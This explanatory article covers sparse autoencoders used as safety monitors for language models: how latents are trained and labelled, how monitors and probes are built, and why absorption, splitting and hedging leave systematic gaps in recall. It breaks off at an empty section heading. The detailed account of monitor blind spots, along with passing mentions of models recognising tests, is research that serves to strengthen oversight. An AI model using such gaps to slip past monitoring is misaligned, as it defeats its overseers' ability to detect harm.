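# Sparse autoencoders as safety monitors for language models: how they work and how reliable they are

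## What a sparse autoencoder monitor is

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites a language model's internal state as a short list of active units. Researchers train it on the numbers the language model computes while processing text, and many of the resulting units respond to recognizable things, such as Arabic script, DNA sequences or criminal content. A safety monitor is a detector that runs alongside a model and raises an alarm when a request or the model's own behavior looks dangerous. The idea of using SAEs to build safety monitors goes back at least to a 2023 report from the AI company Anthropic, by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues. *Towards Monosemanticity* lists monitoring a network for the activation of a specific unit as one of the things a good decomposition of the network would make possible.

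Many existing monitors use a separate model to classify the text of the prompt or the reply. A monitor on the internal state uses what the language model computes while producing the reply. This may include information that doesn't appear in the reply, such as whether the model is treating a situation as a test.

### Activations and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes an activation, h, for every token, which is a vector usually a few thousand numbers long. Each layer reads from a running vector, called the residual stream, and adds its result back to it. Monitors are usually attached to the residual stream because it carries everything that later layers use to predict the next token.

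The activation at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. As Mallagundla and Patel explain in *Train on prefill, monitor at decode* (2026), the model computes it the same way whether reading a finished text or writing a new one. A developer can therefore train a detector on stored conversations and run it unchanged on each token the model generates.

The obvious way to interpret an activation is to look at its coordinates one by one. This mostly fails. In the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied, a single neuron (one coordinate of the activation inside a layer) responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition: the network stores more concepts than it has dimensions, because each concept gets a direction in the space and not a coordinate of its own. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature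 Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory and its applications, write the activation as a weighted sum:

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

Here wᵢ is the direction for concept i, fᵢ is the strength of that concept on this token, and d is larger than the number of dimensions. That many directions cannot all be at right angles, so some overlap, and a readout along one direction also includes a little of the concepts that overlap with it. The scheme works because concepts are sparse, meaning that nearly all the fᵢ are zero on any given token, so overlapping concepts seldom appear together.

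In the smallest case, two concepts share one dimension, with positive numbers representing the first and negative numbers the second. As both concepts become rarer, a readout that cuts off at zero recovers them almost perfectly, while any purely linear readout leaves at least half of each concept's variance unexplained. Researchers dispute how well this picture fits trained models, but SAEs are based on it, and it is why they contain a cut-off.

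### The autoencoder

An SAE tries to undo the sum. Its encoder turns the activation into a much longer vector, whose entries are the latents:

f(h) = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

Its decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

ĥ = W_dec f(h) + b_dec

W_enc and W_dec are matrices, b_enc and b_dec are vectors of offsets, and σ is a function that sets most latents to zero. Each latent has a row in the encoder, which governs when it fires, and a column in the decoder, which is the direction it contributes when it does. The columns together form the dictionary. Training adjusts all of this to make the following loss small, on average, over a large stock of activations:

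L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ S(f(h))

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. S measures how active the latents are, and λ sets how heavily the loss penalizes that activity. The loss uses no human labels, and no term in it rewards a latent for matching a human concept. Researchers rely on the match arising by itself. They reason that if the model builds its activations from a few recurring parts at a time, the description with the lowest loss will use those parts.

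The main designs differ in how they choose which latents fire. The original design uses ReLU with an L1 penalty. A latent fires when its entry in W_enc h + b_enc (its pre-activation) is positive, and the penalty S is the sum of all latent values, which pushes most of them to zero. TopK keeps only the k largest pre-activations on each token, so it needs no penalty. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold, leaving pre-activations above it unchanged and setting those below it to zero. It also penalizes the number of active latents.

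If four latents have pre-activations of 3.0, 1.2, 0.4 and −0.5, the first three fire under ReLU, only the first fires under TopK with k = 1, and the first two fire under JumpReLU with thresholds of 1.0. This difference matters for monitoring because under TopK a latent can stop firing when other latents' pre-activations increase, even if its own has not changed.

Dictionaries vary widely in size. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) uses an SAE with about a million latents for one layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B. Its L0, the average number of latents active on a token, is 107, or roughly one latent in ten thousand.

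Even very large dictionaries miss part of a model's activations. Shi and colleagues report that the dictionaries Anthropic trained on its model Claude 3 Sonnet, with up to about 34 million latents, explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, which leaves up to 35% unexplained. A monitor that uses only latents cannot detect a signal that lies entirely in the unexplained part.

### How latents get their labels

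Training produces thousands or millions of latents, identified only by number. There are too many for people to interpret by hand, so a language model writes an explanation for each. The method comes from work on individual neurons. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (May 2023) used GPT-4 to write and score an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older model. The vast majority of the explanations scored poorly, though somewhat more than 1,000 scored at least 0.8.

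In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built an open version of the procedure for SAEs. They run the model and its SAE over 10 million tokens of general text and note where each latent fires. For each latent, they then show an explainer model 40 snippets of 32 tokens, with the tokens where the latent fired marked, and ask for a short description. One latent fired on phrases like "will return to", "circle back" and "forced to retreat", and the explainer described it as responding to words for movement or change, often a return or a reversal. Describing a million latents this way costs about $200.

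To score the description, a scorer model then receives it without the activations and has to predict them. In the original test, simulation, the scorer guesses how strongly the latent fires at every token, and the score is the correlation between its guesses and the actual activations. Paulo and colleagues added tests that need less compute. In detection, the scorer picks out the snippets on which the latent fires at all. In fuzzing, it picks out the snippets in which the marked tokens are the ones where the latent fires. A description that identifies the right word but the wrong context can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection.

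The quality of a description depends heavily on which snippets the explainer sees, and these are commonly the ones on which the latent fires most strongly. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions written from the top examples alone are often concise and accurate for those examples but fail to cover the latent's other firings. When snippets are sampled from the whole range of activation strengths, some descriptions are too broad to be informative. Bricken and colleagues had already found that top examples can mislead in the case of neurons, many of which seem to represent one thing when they fire most strongly but respond to a mixture of things when they fire more weakly.

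A more serious problem for a monitor is that sampling more widely across the latent's range of activations cannot reveal missed cases, which are texts that contain the concept but leave the latent at zero. They could turn up only among the non-firing snippets used as contrast in the scoring, where they are rare. If a concept occurs in one snippet in 1,000 and the latent fires on half of those, a random sample of fifty non-firing snippets will include a missed case about one time in forty. The label would therefore score nearly as well as if the latent missed nothing.

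*Towards Monosemanticity* gives a real example, a latent that fires on Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent fires, and 98% of those on which it fires strongly. The latent is excellent by the usual standard, but in a random sample of text it did not fire on five occurrences of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article. A different Arabic latent fired on exactly those tokens. Researchers call it absorption when a more specific latent takes over some of a general latent's cases, and splitting when several narrower latents divide a concept among them.

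Tian and colleagues make the same point about a hypothetical latent for harmful requests, whose examples would show what it fires on but not which harmful requests it misses. They had a language model write new texts resembling each latent's examples and measured how often the latent fired on them, which they call its sensitivity. Among 1,347 latents whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, meaning they missed at least half of the new texts, and 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less. A latent with a high label score therefore usually fires when it should, but the score doesn't guarantee it. Results for neurons were worse. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether GPT-2 neurons fire on all and only the text that OpenAI's explanations describe, and reported high error rates even for the most confident explanations.

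### Three monitors and the linear probe

The simplest SAE monitor uses one latent. A developer looks through the labels for one that fits, say latent j with the description "requests for help with violence", and raises an alarm when

max over tokens t of f_j(h_t) > τ

A low threshold τ catches more but also produces more false alarms. The monitor needs very little labelled data, only enough to set τ and check that the latent's label is right. With ReLU or JumpReLU, as long as τ is not below the latent's own threshold, the latent exceeds τ exactly when its encoder row multiplied by h, plus an offset, exceeds τ. This is a linear test on the raw activation h, so the one-latent monitor is a linear classifier whose direction comes from sparsity training. Its accuracy depends on how well that direction fits the concept.

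A k-sparse SAE probe uses several latents. The developer collects labelled examples, ranks the latents by how differently they fire on harmful and harmless ones, keeps the best k, and fits a classifier to those:

score(h) = a₁f_j₁(h) + … + a_k f_j_k(h) + b

With k at 5 or 10, the probe can capture a concept that is split across several latents, and a person can still read the whole list of latents. The restriction comes from work on neurons. According to Shi and colleagues, researchers wanted to find out how narrowly a model localises a property, so they limited the number of coordinates a probe could use.

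In the most powerful design, a classifier takes all the latents as input, scores each token, and pools the scores into one result for the conversation. The choice of pooling rule matters. Suppose 20 tokens in a conversation of 1,000 score 5 and the rest score 0. The mean is 0.1, which a long harmless chat might easily reach. The maximum is 5, but a single stray token can also raise the maximum, so a developer may prefer to average the scores within a short moving window.

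Practical systems combine these designs. Mallagundla and Patel keep 150 latents from each of ten layers and feed the 1,500 values into a small sequence model, which labels each token using the earlier ones as context. The labels are business topics, such as legal or financial, rather than harms.

A linear probe skips the autoencoder. It scores the raw activation,

score(h) = w·h + b

with w fitted to labelled examples. One recipe takes the mean activation over texts that contain the concept and subtracts the mean over texts that do not; logistic regression is the common alternative. Pooling works as before. At run time the probe costs one dot product per token, against one for every latent in the dictionary if the monitor needs them all. The blog Astral Codex Ten, in an explainer of 2026, calls it "the dumbest possible technique" and still a workhorse: Anthropic used one to estimate how often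 its model Claude Mythos Preview recognised that it was in a test. The weakness is that a probe is only as good as its examples. If the researchers collected texts about cats as pets and the model represents cats in metaphor along another direction, the probe may miss the metaphors.

An SAE computes its latents from h alone, so they cannot contain any information about the text that h lacks. An SAE monitor can therefore beat a well-fitted probe only if the encoder puts the same information in a form from which a classifier learns faster or generalises better.

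### What SAEs were meant to add

An SAE learns its dictionary without labels, which is an advantage because examples of real misconduct are scarce and unlabelled text is plentiful. However, a developer still needs labelled cases to choose latents and to find out what a threshold misses. Training SAEs can also take a lot of compute. According to Shi and colleagues, training Gemma Scope, an open collection of more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, used over 20% of the compute that went into training GPT-3, whereas a linear probe takes one small fit per concept.

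Another advantage is that a reviewer can see which latents drove the score and dismiss an alarm that rested on, say, a latent for chemistry textbooks. A linear probe gives the reviewer only a number. How useful the latents are to the reviewer depends on their labels, which have the faults described above.

The easiest hope to test is that SAE monitors cope better with distribution shift, when the data differ from the training data. A linear probe can use any pattern in thousands of coordinates that happens to separate its training examples. If all the harmful examples were short questions, it may partly have learned to detect short questions. A probe limited to a few latents with sensible labels has fewer accidental patterns to use, and a person can remove any latent that looks irrelevant. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, chose performance under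 distribution shift as their test of whether SAEs were worth pursuing. They tried to detect harmful intent in user prompts, and linear probes did better than SAE probes. Their result weakens the argument for SAE monitors considerably, though it comes from one task.

SAEs might also help find problems that nobody thought to look for, the one hoped-for use in which linear probes don't compete with them. Fitting a probe requires someone to name the concept first and collect examples of it, while an SAE's dictionary offers candidate concepts before anyone has chosen a target. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, for instance, contained latents that Anthropic's researchers described as responding to vulnerabilities in code, sycophancy, deception and power-seeking. Shi and colleagues rightly treat these as hand-picked successes, which show that an SAE can propose candidates but don't establish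 how well the candidates detect anything.

### Counting alarms

Two rates describe how a monitor performs at a given threshold. Recall is the share of harmful cases that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but cannot lower it. Researchers often summarise performance across all thresholds with the AUROC, the probability that the monitor scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one. The AUROC is 0.5 for random scoring and 1 for a perfect monitor.

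Harm is rare in ordinary traffic, so even a monitor with a low false-positive rate can raise mostly false alarms. If 100 of 1,000,000 conversations are harmful, a monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate flags 90 of the harmful conversations and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Fewer than 1% of its 10,089 alarms are correct. For half the alarms to be correct at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or about one harmless conversation in 11,000.

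Monitors with the same AUROC can produce very different numbers of false alarms, so a comparison that reports only AUROC can miss this difference. One detector might score 90% of harmful cases above every harmless one and scatter the other 10% at random among the harmless ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.95. Another might score every harmful case above exactly 95% of the harmless ones, which also gives 0.95. On the traffic above, the first can flag 90 harmful conversations with no false alarms, while the second catches none until its operator accepts a false-positive rate of 5%, or 49,995 false alarms.

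A monitor with low precision can still be useful if its alarms only trigger a closer look. Mallagundla and Patel cite Constitutional Classifiers++, a defence against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), which uses a probe that takes little compute as a first stage before a larger classifier. In the example, such a first stage would pass on 10,089 conversations, about 1% of the traffic. The second stage could clear most of the false alarms, but it could not catch the ten harmful conversations that the first stage had missed.

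## Why training for sparsity makes latents miss cases

An SAE can lower its training loss by keeping a general latent at zero wherever a more specific latent fires. The Arabic-script latent that stayed at zero on "al-" fits this pattern. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) named the pattern "absorption" and explained, for a case with only two concepts, why the loss favours it.

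### The two-concept case

Let w₁ be the direction of a general concept, such as harmful requests, and w₂ the direction of a more specific one, such as requests for help making nerve agents. Every request for help making nerve agents is harmful, so w₂ never appears without w₁. Suppose the two directions have length 1, lie at right angles, and appear with strength 1 or not at all. The activation h is then 0 for a harmless request, w₁ + w₂ for a request about making nerve agents, and w₁ for any other harmful request.

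A faithful dictionary gives each concept its own latent. Latent 1 has w₁ as both its encoder row and its decoder column, and latent 2 has w₂ as both. When h = w₁ + w₂, each latent has activation 1, so the L1 penalty is 2.

The absorbing dictionary alters what latent 1 reads and what latent 2 writes. Latent 1's encoder row becomes w₁ − w₂. This still gives 1 on w₁, but on w₁ + w₂ it gives

(w₁ − w₂)·(w₁ + w₂) = 1 − 1 = 0

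Latent 2 now has to supply both directions, so its decoder column becomes (w₁ + w₂)/√2, where dividing by √2 keeps the column's length at 1. It fires with value √2 and writes exactly w₁ + w₂. The reconstruction is as good as before, and the penalty is √2, or about 1.41.

| Activation | Faithful: latents 1 and 2 | L1 penalty | Absorbing: latents 1 and 2 | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
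| w₁ | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| w₁ + w₂ | 1, 1 | 2 | 0, √2 | √2 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly, so their losses differ only in the penalty, and the absorbing dictionary has the lower loss for any positive λ. If the general concept appears on 25% of tokens and the specific one on 5%, the average penalty falls from 0.30 to about 0.27. No other exact dictionary with columns of length 1 and no offsets can do better, because the lengths of the pieces that add up to h must total at least the length of h. This minimum is 1 for w₁ and √2 for w₁ + w₂, and the absorbing dictionary reaches it in both cases.

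The √2 follows from the formulas in *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which proposes changing the training loss to discourage absorption. In Chanin and colleagues' original derivation, the columns can have any length, so latent 2 can write both directions while firing at 1, and the penalty falls from 2 to 1. Chanin and colleagues also consider dictionaries partway between the ones with and without absorption, in which latent 1 reads w₁ − δw₂ and latent 2 writes w₂ + δw₁, with δ between 0 and 1. All of these reconstruct exactly, and the penalty on w₁ + w₂ is 2 − δ. Every small step towards absorption therefore lowers the loss, which matters because gradient descent trains the SAE in small steps.

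TopK has no L1 penalty, but it also favours absorption. Jin and colleagues point out that the faithful dictionary uses two of the k places to represent w₁ + w₂, while the absorbing one uses only one. The free place can go to another latent, which reduces the reconstruction error elsewhere in the activation. Absorption also lowers JumpReLU's penalty, which depends on the number of active latents.

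### What trained autoencoders do

Shi and colleagues caution that the derivation compares dictionaries within one idealised family and does not prove that training ends at the absorbing one. Chanin and colleagues therefore trained small SAEs with four latents on artificial activations. The activations contained four concepts in a 50-dimensional space, one appearing 25% of the time and the others 5% each. When the concepts appeared independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one of the rarer concepts appeared only alongside the common one, the common concept's latent failed to activate in exactly those cases, and the rarer concept's latent added both concepts' directions to the reconstruction. The latents for the other two concepts remained correct.

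With messier data, the general latent may fire weakly instead of not firing at all. In one variant, Chanin and colleagues varied the strength of the general concept while the specific concept was present at strength 1. The general latent fired at 0.22 when its concept had strength 1, at 0.12 when the strength was 0.9, and not at all at 0.75. In another variant, the specific concept appeared without the general one 5% of the time, and the general latent fired at 0.67 when both concepts were present. A monitor with a threshold of 0.5 would catch cases with both concepts in the second variant but miss them in the first. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in a variant of TopK, using a slightly larger set of twelve concepts.

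The clearest example from a language model is a latent in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B that fires on most tokens beginning with S but not on "short", where a latent for the word "short" fires instead. The "short" latent's decoder column is only about a fifth as aligned as the main latent's with the direction that a linear probe finds for "starts with S". However, the "short" latent fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of that direction to the SAE's output.

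Chanin and colleagues then prompted the model for the first letter of "short" and set the "short" latent to zero. The model's score for S, measured against the average of the other letters, fell sharply, while removing any other latent had little effect. When they first removed the "starts with S" direction from the "short" latent's output, setting that latent to zero no longer made much difference. The model was therefore using the general concept on a token where the general latent did not activate. This is good evidence for the mechanism, though it comes from one latent in one SAE.

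### Recall for a monitor with one latent

Suppose a developer builds a monitor on latent 1 of the absorbing dictionary, and 10% of harmful requests concern nerve agents. The monitor's recall is 90% overall and 0% on nerve agents. It raises no false alarms, and the examples that activate the latent most strongly are all harmful requests, so a person or a language model that reads them will confirm the label "harmful requests".

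A monitor that missed a random 10% of harmful requests would have the same recall but be much safer. A user who made five independent attempts would have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting all five past it, whereas the absorbing dictionary's latent misses every request about nerve agents. The latent's recall also depends on the mix of requests, and would drop to 50% if nerve agents grew to half of the harmful traffic.

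The raw activation has no such gap, because w₁·h is 1 on both w₁ and w₁ + w₂. A single latent could also avoid the gap. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a concept as a set of examples and a ReLU latent as everything on one side of a flat boundary. It shows that one latent can pick out a concept exactly when the smallest convex region around the concept's examples doesn't touch the smallest closed convex region around everything else. In the two-concept case, a flat boundary can separate the two harmful activations from 0, so one latent could flag both, but sparsity training moves the latent away from that solution.

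### Splitting

The same arithmetic produces splitting when a concept always appears with one of its variants. Suppose every harmful request is about either weapons or fraud, so that h is w₁ + v₁ or w₁ + v₂, where v₁ and v₂ are further directions at right angles to w₁ and to each other. A dictionary with one latent for harm and one for each variant incurs a penalty of 2 on every harmful request. Replacing these three latents with two, which write (w₁ + v₁)/√2 and (w₁ + v₂)/√2, reduces the penalty to √2. The general latent disappears because there are no cases where it would fire alone. Jin and colleagues therefore treat splitting and absorption as one mechanism.

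Chanin and colleagues found a split of this kind in another Gemma 2 2B autoencoder, which has one latent for tokens that begin with a capital L and another for those that begin with a lower-case l. They consider such splits fairly harmless because both latents are easy to find, and for some purposes the finer division may even be more useful. But a split may not match any distinction a person would recognise. Shi and colleagues describe work by Makelov and colleagues in which the data came from just two round clusters of points in 100 dimensions. For a wide range of penalty weights, a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two. Many narrow latents can therefore give a lower loss even when the data contain no finer concepts for them to match. In GPT-2 small, Makelov and colleagues also found a simple two-way property spread over at least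 ten latents, most of which fired on small sets of prompts with no evident theme. A developer who searched latent labels for the property would have trouble finding them all.

If a concept is split among several latents, the recall of each is at most its share of the concept. Five latents that divide harmful requests equally have a recall of 20% each. A monitor that raises an alarm when any of the five fires has a recall of 100%, but their false alarms can add up too. If each latent fires on 0.2% of harmless conversations, the combined false-positive rate is between 0.2%, when all five fire on the same conversations, and 1%, when they never overlap. In the earlier example of 1,000,000 conversations, 100 of them harmful, that means between about 2,000 and 10,000 false alarms. To guarantee a combined rate of 0.2%, the developer would have to limit each latent to 0.04%, which requires higher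 thresholds that would probably lower recall.

Requiring several latents to fire together reduces false alarms instead, but it can't recover missed cases. The region where a set of ReLU latents all fire is convex, and Zhang and colleagues show that no finite set of them can isolate a concept if other examples lie inside the smallest convex region around it. They conclude that splitting is not a general solution for hierarchical concepts, where the task is to separate a specific concept from the rest of the general one.

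### When a probe on many latents escapes

Absorption moves information from one latent to another without destroying it. In the two-concept case, the weighted sum

f₁(h) + f₂(h)/√2

is 0, 1 and 1 on the three activations, exactly like the raw reading w₁·h. An SAE probe with those weights would have no gap. Whether it finds them depends on its labelled examples.

If the examples include nerve-agent requests, latent 2 fires on some of the harmful examples and none of the harmless ones, and a classifier with access to all the latents gives it a positive weight. A k-sparse probe may still drop it. Suppose latents are ranked by the difference between their average values on harmful and harmless examples. When nerve agents make up 10% of the harmful examples, latent 1 scores 0.9 and latent 2 scores about 0.14. When they make up 1%, latent 2 scores about 0.014. Irrelevant latents that happen to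 differ slightly more between the two sets would then take its place, so when k is small, the probe is most likely to drop latents for rare kinds of harmful request.

Now suppose the training examples contain no nerve-agent requests, and the first ones arrive after deployment. Latent 2 is zero on every training example, so fitting leaves its weight at zero. Latent 1 has all the weight but is zero on the new requests, so the SAE probe scores them 0, the same as harmless text. A linear probe fitted to the same examples by the difference in means has w = w₁, and it gives the new requests, whose activation is w₁ + w₂, a score of 1.

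SAE probes should therefore lose more accuracy than linear probes under distribution shift, contrary to the hope that a short list of sensible latents would generalise better. The gap should be largest for kinds of harm that are absent from the labelled examples but common enough in unlabelled text for the SAE to have a latent for them. If a kind of harm is also missing from the SAE's training text, training will not have pushed the general latent's encoder row to subtract the new direction, so the latent should keep firing.

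The prediction assumes that the model represents the new kind along w₁. If the model uses a different direction, as in the earlier example of cats in metaphor, the linear probe fails too. The derivation also doesn't show whether an SAE probe loses more from absorption than it gains from relying on only a few latents.

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, cite experiments in which SAEs did worse than linear probes on both familiar and unfamiliar data. They suspect that absorption is one of the core reasons, along with hedging, the mixing of correlated concepts in one latent. Kinds of harm missing from the labelled examples can't explain the gap on familiar data. A direct test would leave one kind of harm out of the labelled examples, then check whether the SAE probe's extra misses are the cases where a specific latent writes the general direction. The comparison on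 harmful intent by Smith and colleagues, described later, tests only the predicted outcome.

### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

A smaller dictionary leaves less room for the specific latents involved in absorption, but it also has too few latents for the model's concepts. The reconstruction term of the loss then begins to mix several concepts into the same latent.

Take the same two concepts, with w₁ on 25% of tokens and w₂ on 5%, always together with w₁, but allow only one latent. If the latent reads and writes w₁ alone, it leaves w₂ out on 5% of tokens, for an average squared error of 0.05. Now tilt its direction towards w₂ by an angle θ. The error becomes

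0.20 sin²θ + 0.05 (1 − sin 2θ)

The first term is the error on tokens with w₁ alone, and the second is the error on tokens with both. At small angles, tilting the latent raises the first term in proportion to θ² but lowers the second in proportion to θ, so some tilt always reduces the total error. The error is lowest, at 0.038, when θ is about 13 degrees. The latent's component along w₂ is then a little under a quarter of its component along w₁, close to what Chanin and colleagues found when they trained a one-latent SAE at these frequencies. Raising the L1 penalty didn't remove the mixing.

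Chanin and colleagues saw the same mixing when the two concepts didn't form a hierarchy but one made the other more likely, though here a high enough penalty did prevent it. When one concept made the other less likely, the latent took on a negative component of the second concept, and a higher penalty didn't help. The SAE learned correlated concepts correctly when it had a latent available for each one.

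Positive mixing can cause false alarms in a monitor. For instance, a latent for violence might include some of the direction for military history and fire weakly on harmless history. Negative mixing can cause misses. If harmful requests seldom appear as fiction in the SAE's training text, the latent for harm may subtract some of the fiction direction, so a harmful request written as a story would score lower than a plain one. Both examples are hypothetical, but a monitor has to handle such inputs correctly.

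Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging in SAEs for real language models by adding 64 latents to trained dictionaries and continuing training. If the old latents had been carrying parts of concepts that now had latents of their own, the old decoder columns should shift along the new ones by more than chance. They did so at every width tested on Gemma 2 2B, from 128 latents to 65,536, though the shift was much larger in narrow dictionaries. In a separate trial, the researchers added a single latent to a dictionary of 8,192. The new latent fired on code that loads CSS style sheets into web pages. The old latent that changed most along the new latent's direction was one for the "rel" attribute, which appears mainly in that kind of code.

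Wider dictionaries therefore have more absorption but less hedging. Some newer designs try to fix absorption directly. In *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026), for example, a specific latent can fire only if its general latent does.

### The wrong number of active latents

A dictionary with enough latents for every concept can still mix concepts if too few latents are allowed to fire at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built artificial activations from 50 correlated concepts, with an average of 11 active at a time. An SAE trained with an L0 of 11 recovered the concepts, but when the L0 was 5, every latent mixed concepts together.

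This happens for much the same reason as hedging. With only five latents available for eleven active concepts, some concepts are left out, and a latent can partly make up for this by also writing a little of the concepts that usually accompany its own. The trained dictionary had a mean squared error of 2.73 at an L0 of 5, while the correct dictionary, which the researchers built by hand, had an error of 4.88 at the same L0. They prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the expected error, so training moves away from it even if it starts there. Developers often compare SAEs by their reconstruction error at a given L0, which here would lead them to reject the correct dictionary.

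Setting L0 too high also causes errors. At an L0 of 18, the SAE again learned mixtures of concepts, because the extra active latents let it reconstruct the activations in ways that don't match the concepts. Many latents were still correct.

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured how well k-sparse probes performed on more than 100 classification tasks. For SAEs with 32,768 latents on two small models, performance peaked at an L0 of around 200, while many openly available SAEs have an L0 below 100. In the earlier spelling experiments, Chanin and colleagues found that single latents for first letters did best at a lower L0, between roughly 25 and 100 depending on the layer. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because they come from different tasks and SAE designs, and the spelling experiments tested one latent at a time.

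There may be no single L0 that suits every latent. Chanin and colleagues found that the best L0 varied by letter, with rare letters such as Z doing best at the lowest setting, and they warn against inferring the best L0 from averages. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that an L0 of 750 was too high for some latents in a Gemma SAE and too low for others. In the spelling task, latents trained at a low L0 tended to be seldom wrong when they fired but to miss many cases, while those trained at a high L0 tended to catch more cases but be wrong more often. A developer who picks the SAE with the cleanest-looking examples may therefore end up with poor recall.

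### Whether such a dictionary is wrong

An absorbing dictionary may still describe the model correctly. In the two-concept case it rebuilds every activation exactly, and the activations alone don't show that the faithful dictionary is closer to how the model works. Similarly, Shi and colleagues point out that when a latent merges correlated concepts, the model may merge them too. A dictionary that separated them would then describe the model less accurately, even though it matched a human list of concepts better. They also note that researchers have measured absorption against the directions of supervised probes, which are trained on human labels. Zhang and colleagues go further and treat the set of inputs on which a latent fires as a concept in its own right, whether or not people have a word for it.

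The experiment on "short" is some evidence against this reply, because the model used the general direction on the token where the general latent did not activate. In other cases the reply could well be right, and it would then be a full answer for someone who studies how models work.

The user of a monitor has decided in advance what to detect, so a nerve-agent request that passes without an alarm is a miss, even if "harmful requests other than nerve agents" is one of the model's natural categories. A latent that tracks this category could still be useful if its label listed the exceptions, since the developer could then add the latents that cover them, but the usual labelling methods seldom find these exceptions.

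## How often trained autoencoders miss or divide a concept

Counting the cases that a latent misses requires knowing which inputs contain its concept. Nobody has a complete set of correct labels for harmful intent, so Chanin and colleagues measured absorption on the first letter of a token, which has nothing to do with safety but is known for every token.

### The first-letter test

Most of the measurements use Gemma 2 2B and its Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. Each prompt lists a few other words with their first letters, followed by the token in question, and the model has to supply that token's first letter. Gemma 2 2B does this well, so the letter must be available somewhere in its activations. The researchers recorded the residual stream at that token and set aside a fifth of the tokens for testing.

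For each letter, they fitted a linear probe to these activations. The probe shows which tokens the letter can be read from, and its weights give a reference direction for the concept. They then took the latent whose encoder row was most closely aligned with that direction. Using labelled examples to pick the best single latent gave almost the same results.

No SAE matched the probes on F1, a score that is high only when both recall and precision (the share of alarms that are correct) are high. The "starts with S" latent described earlier has an F1 of 0.81, which would mean a recall of 0.68 if it never fired on a wrong token.

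Low recall alone doesn't show that absorption caused the misses. Chanin and colleagues attribute them in four steps:

1. They use k-sparse probes to find every latent that does a substantial part of the work for a letter, so that a concept split between two latents doesn't count as missed.
2. They collect the tokens that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which none of those latents fires.
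3. For each of these tokens, they estimate how far the model's score for the right letter would fall if they set each of the other latents to zero.
4. They count the miss as absorption if one latent's effect exceeds every other latent's by at least 1.0, and if its decoder column points at least slightly along the probe's direction (a cosine similarity above 0.025).

The absorption rate is the number of tokens that pass step 4 divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly. Step 3 checks for a causal effect, because another latent could write some of the letter's direction without affecting the model's output. On "short", the absorbing latent had an effect of more than 6, while every other latent's was well below 0.5. The researchers chose the thresholds by inspecting cases, and they say any margin between 0.5 and 3.0 would have worked as well as 1.0.

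Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones. Shi and colleagues put the highest mean rates at about 0.35. At that rate, another latent fired in place of the main ones on about a third of the tokens where the letter was readable, so a monitor built on the main latents could have caught at most about 65% of those tokens. Rates were higher in wider dictionaries and at lower L0. They varied a lot from letter to letter but showed no clear pattern by layer. Chanin and colleagues also trained a few SAEs on two small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and found absorption both in those with an L1 penalty and in those with TopK.

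A developer can't simply choose the settings with the lowest absorption, because of the costs in precision and hedging described earlier.

### What the absorption rate leaves out

The rate probably understates absorption in spelling, because it counts a case only if the main latents do not activate at all and a single other latent dominates. It misses cases where the main latent activates weakly, as in some of the experiments on artificial data, and cases where two or three latents share the general direction.

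The test also stops working by about layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B. By then the model has copied the letter from the token to the position where it will answer, so changing latents at the original token no longer affects the answer. Chanin and colleagues expect absorption to continue in later layers. They describe a variant that measures what share of the probe's direction a latent writes, instead of checking the latent's causal effect. This variant would work at any layer, but it wouldn't show that the model uses what the latent writes.

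The metric could also count absorption where there is none, and Shi and colleagues point out that nobody has estimated how often it does. The routine metric omits the final check on "short", in which the researchers removed the letter's direction from the absorbing latent. It could therefore include a latent that affects spelling for some other reason.

It's also unclear how well the absorption rate for spelling predicts the rate for harmful requests. Every occurrence of "short" begins with S, so the hierarchy is exact, and a large dictionary has latents for many individual words. Kinds of harmful request overlap and have vague boundaries, so absorption might be weaker there. But it might be just as strong for kinds common enough in the SAE's training text to have their own latents.

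For safety monitoring, though, the main difficulty is that the metric needs labels. To measure absorption in a latent for harmful requests, a developer would first need to train a linear probe that catches harmful requests the latent misses, and could then deploy the probe instead of the latent. The metric can't be computed where no labels exist, which is where an SAE would be most useful. If the labelled examples include no requests about nerve agents, a latent's failure to activate on such requests doesn't affect its measured absorption rate.

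### Measuring splits

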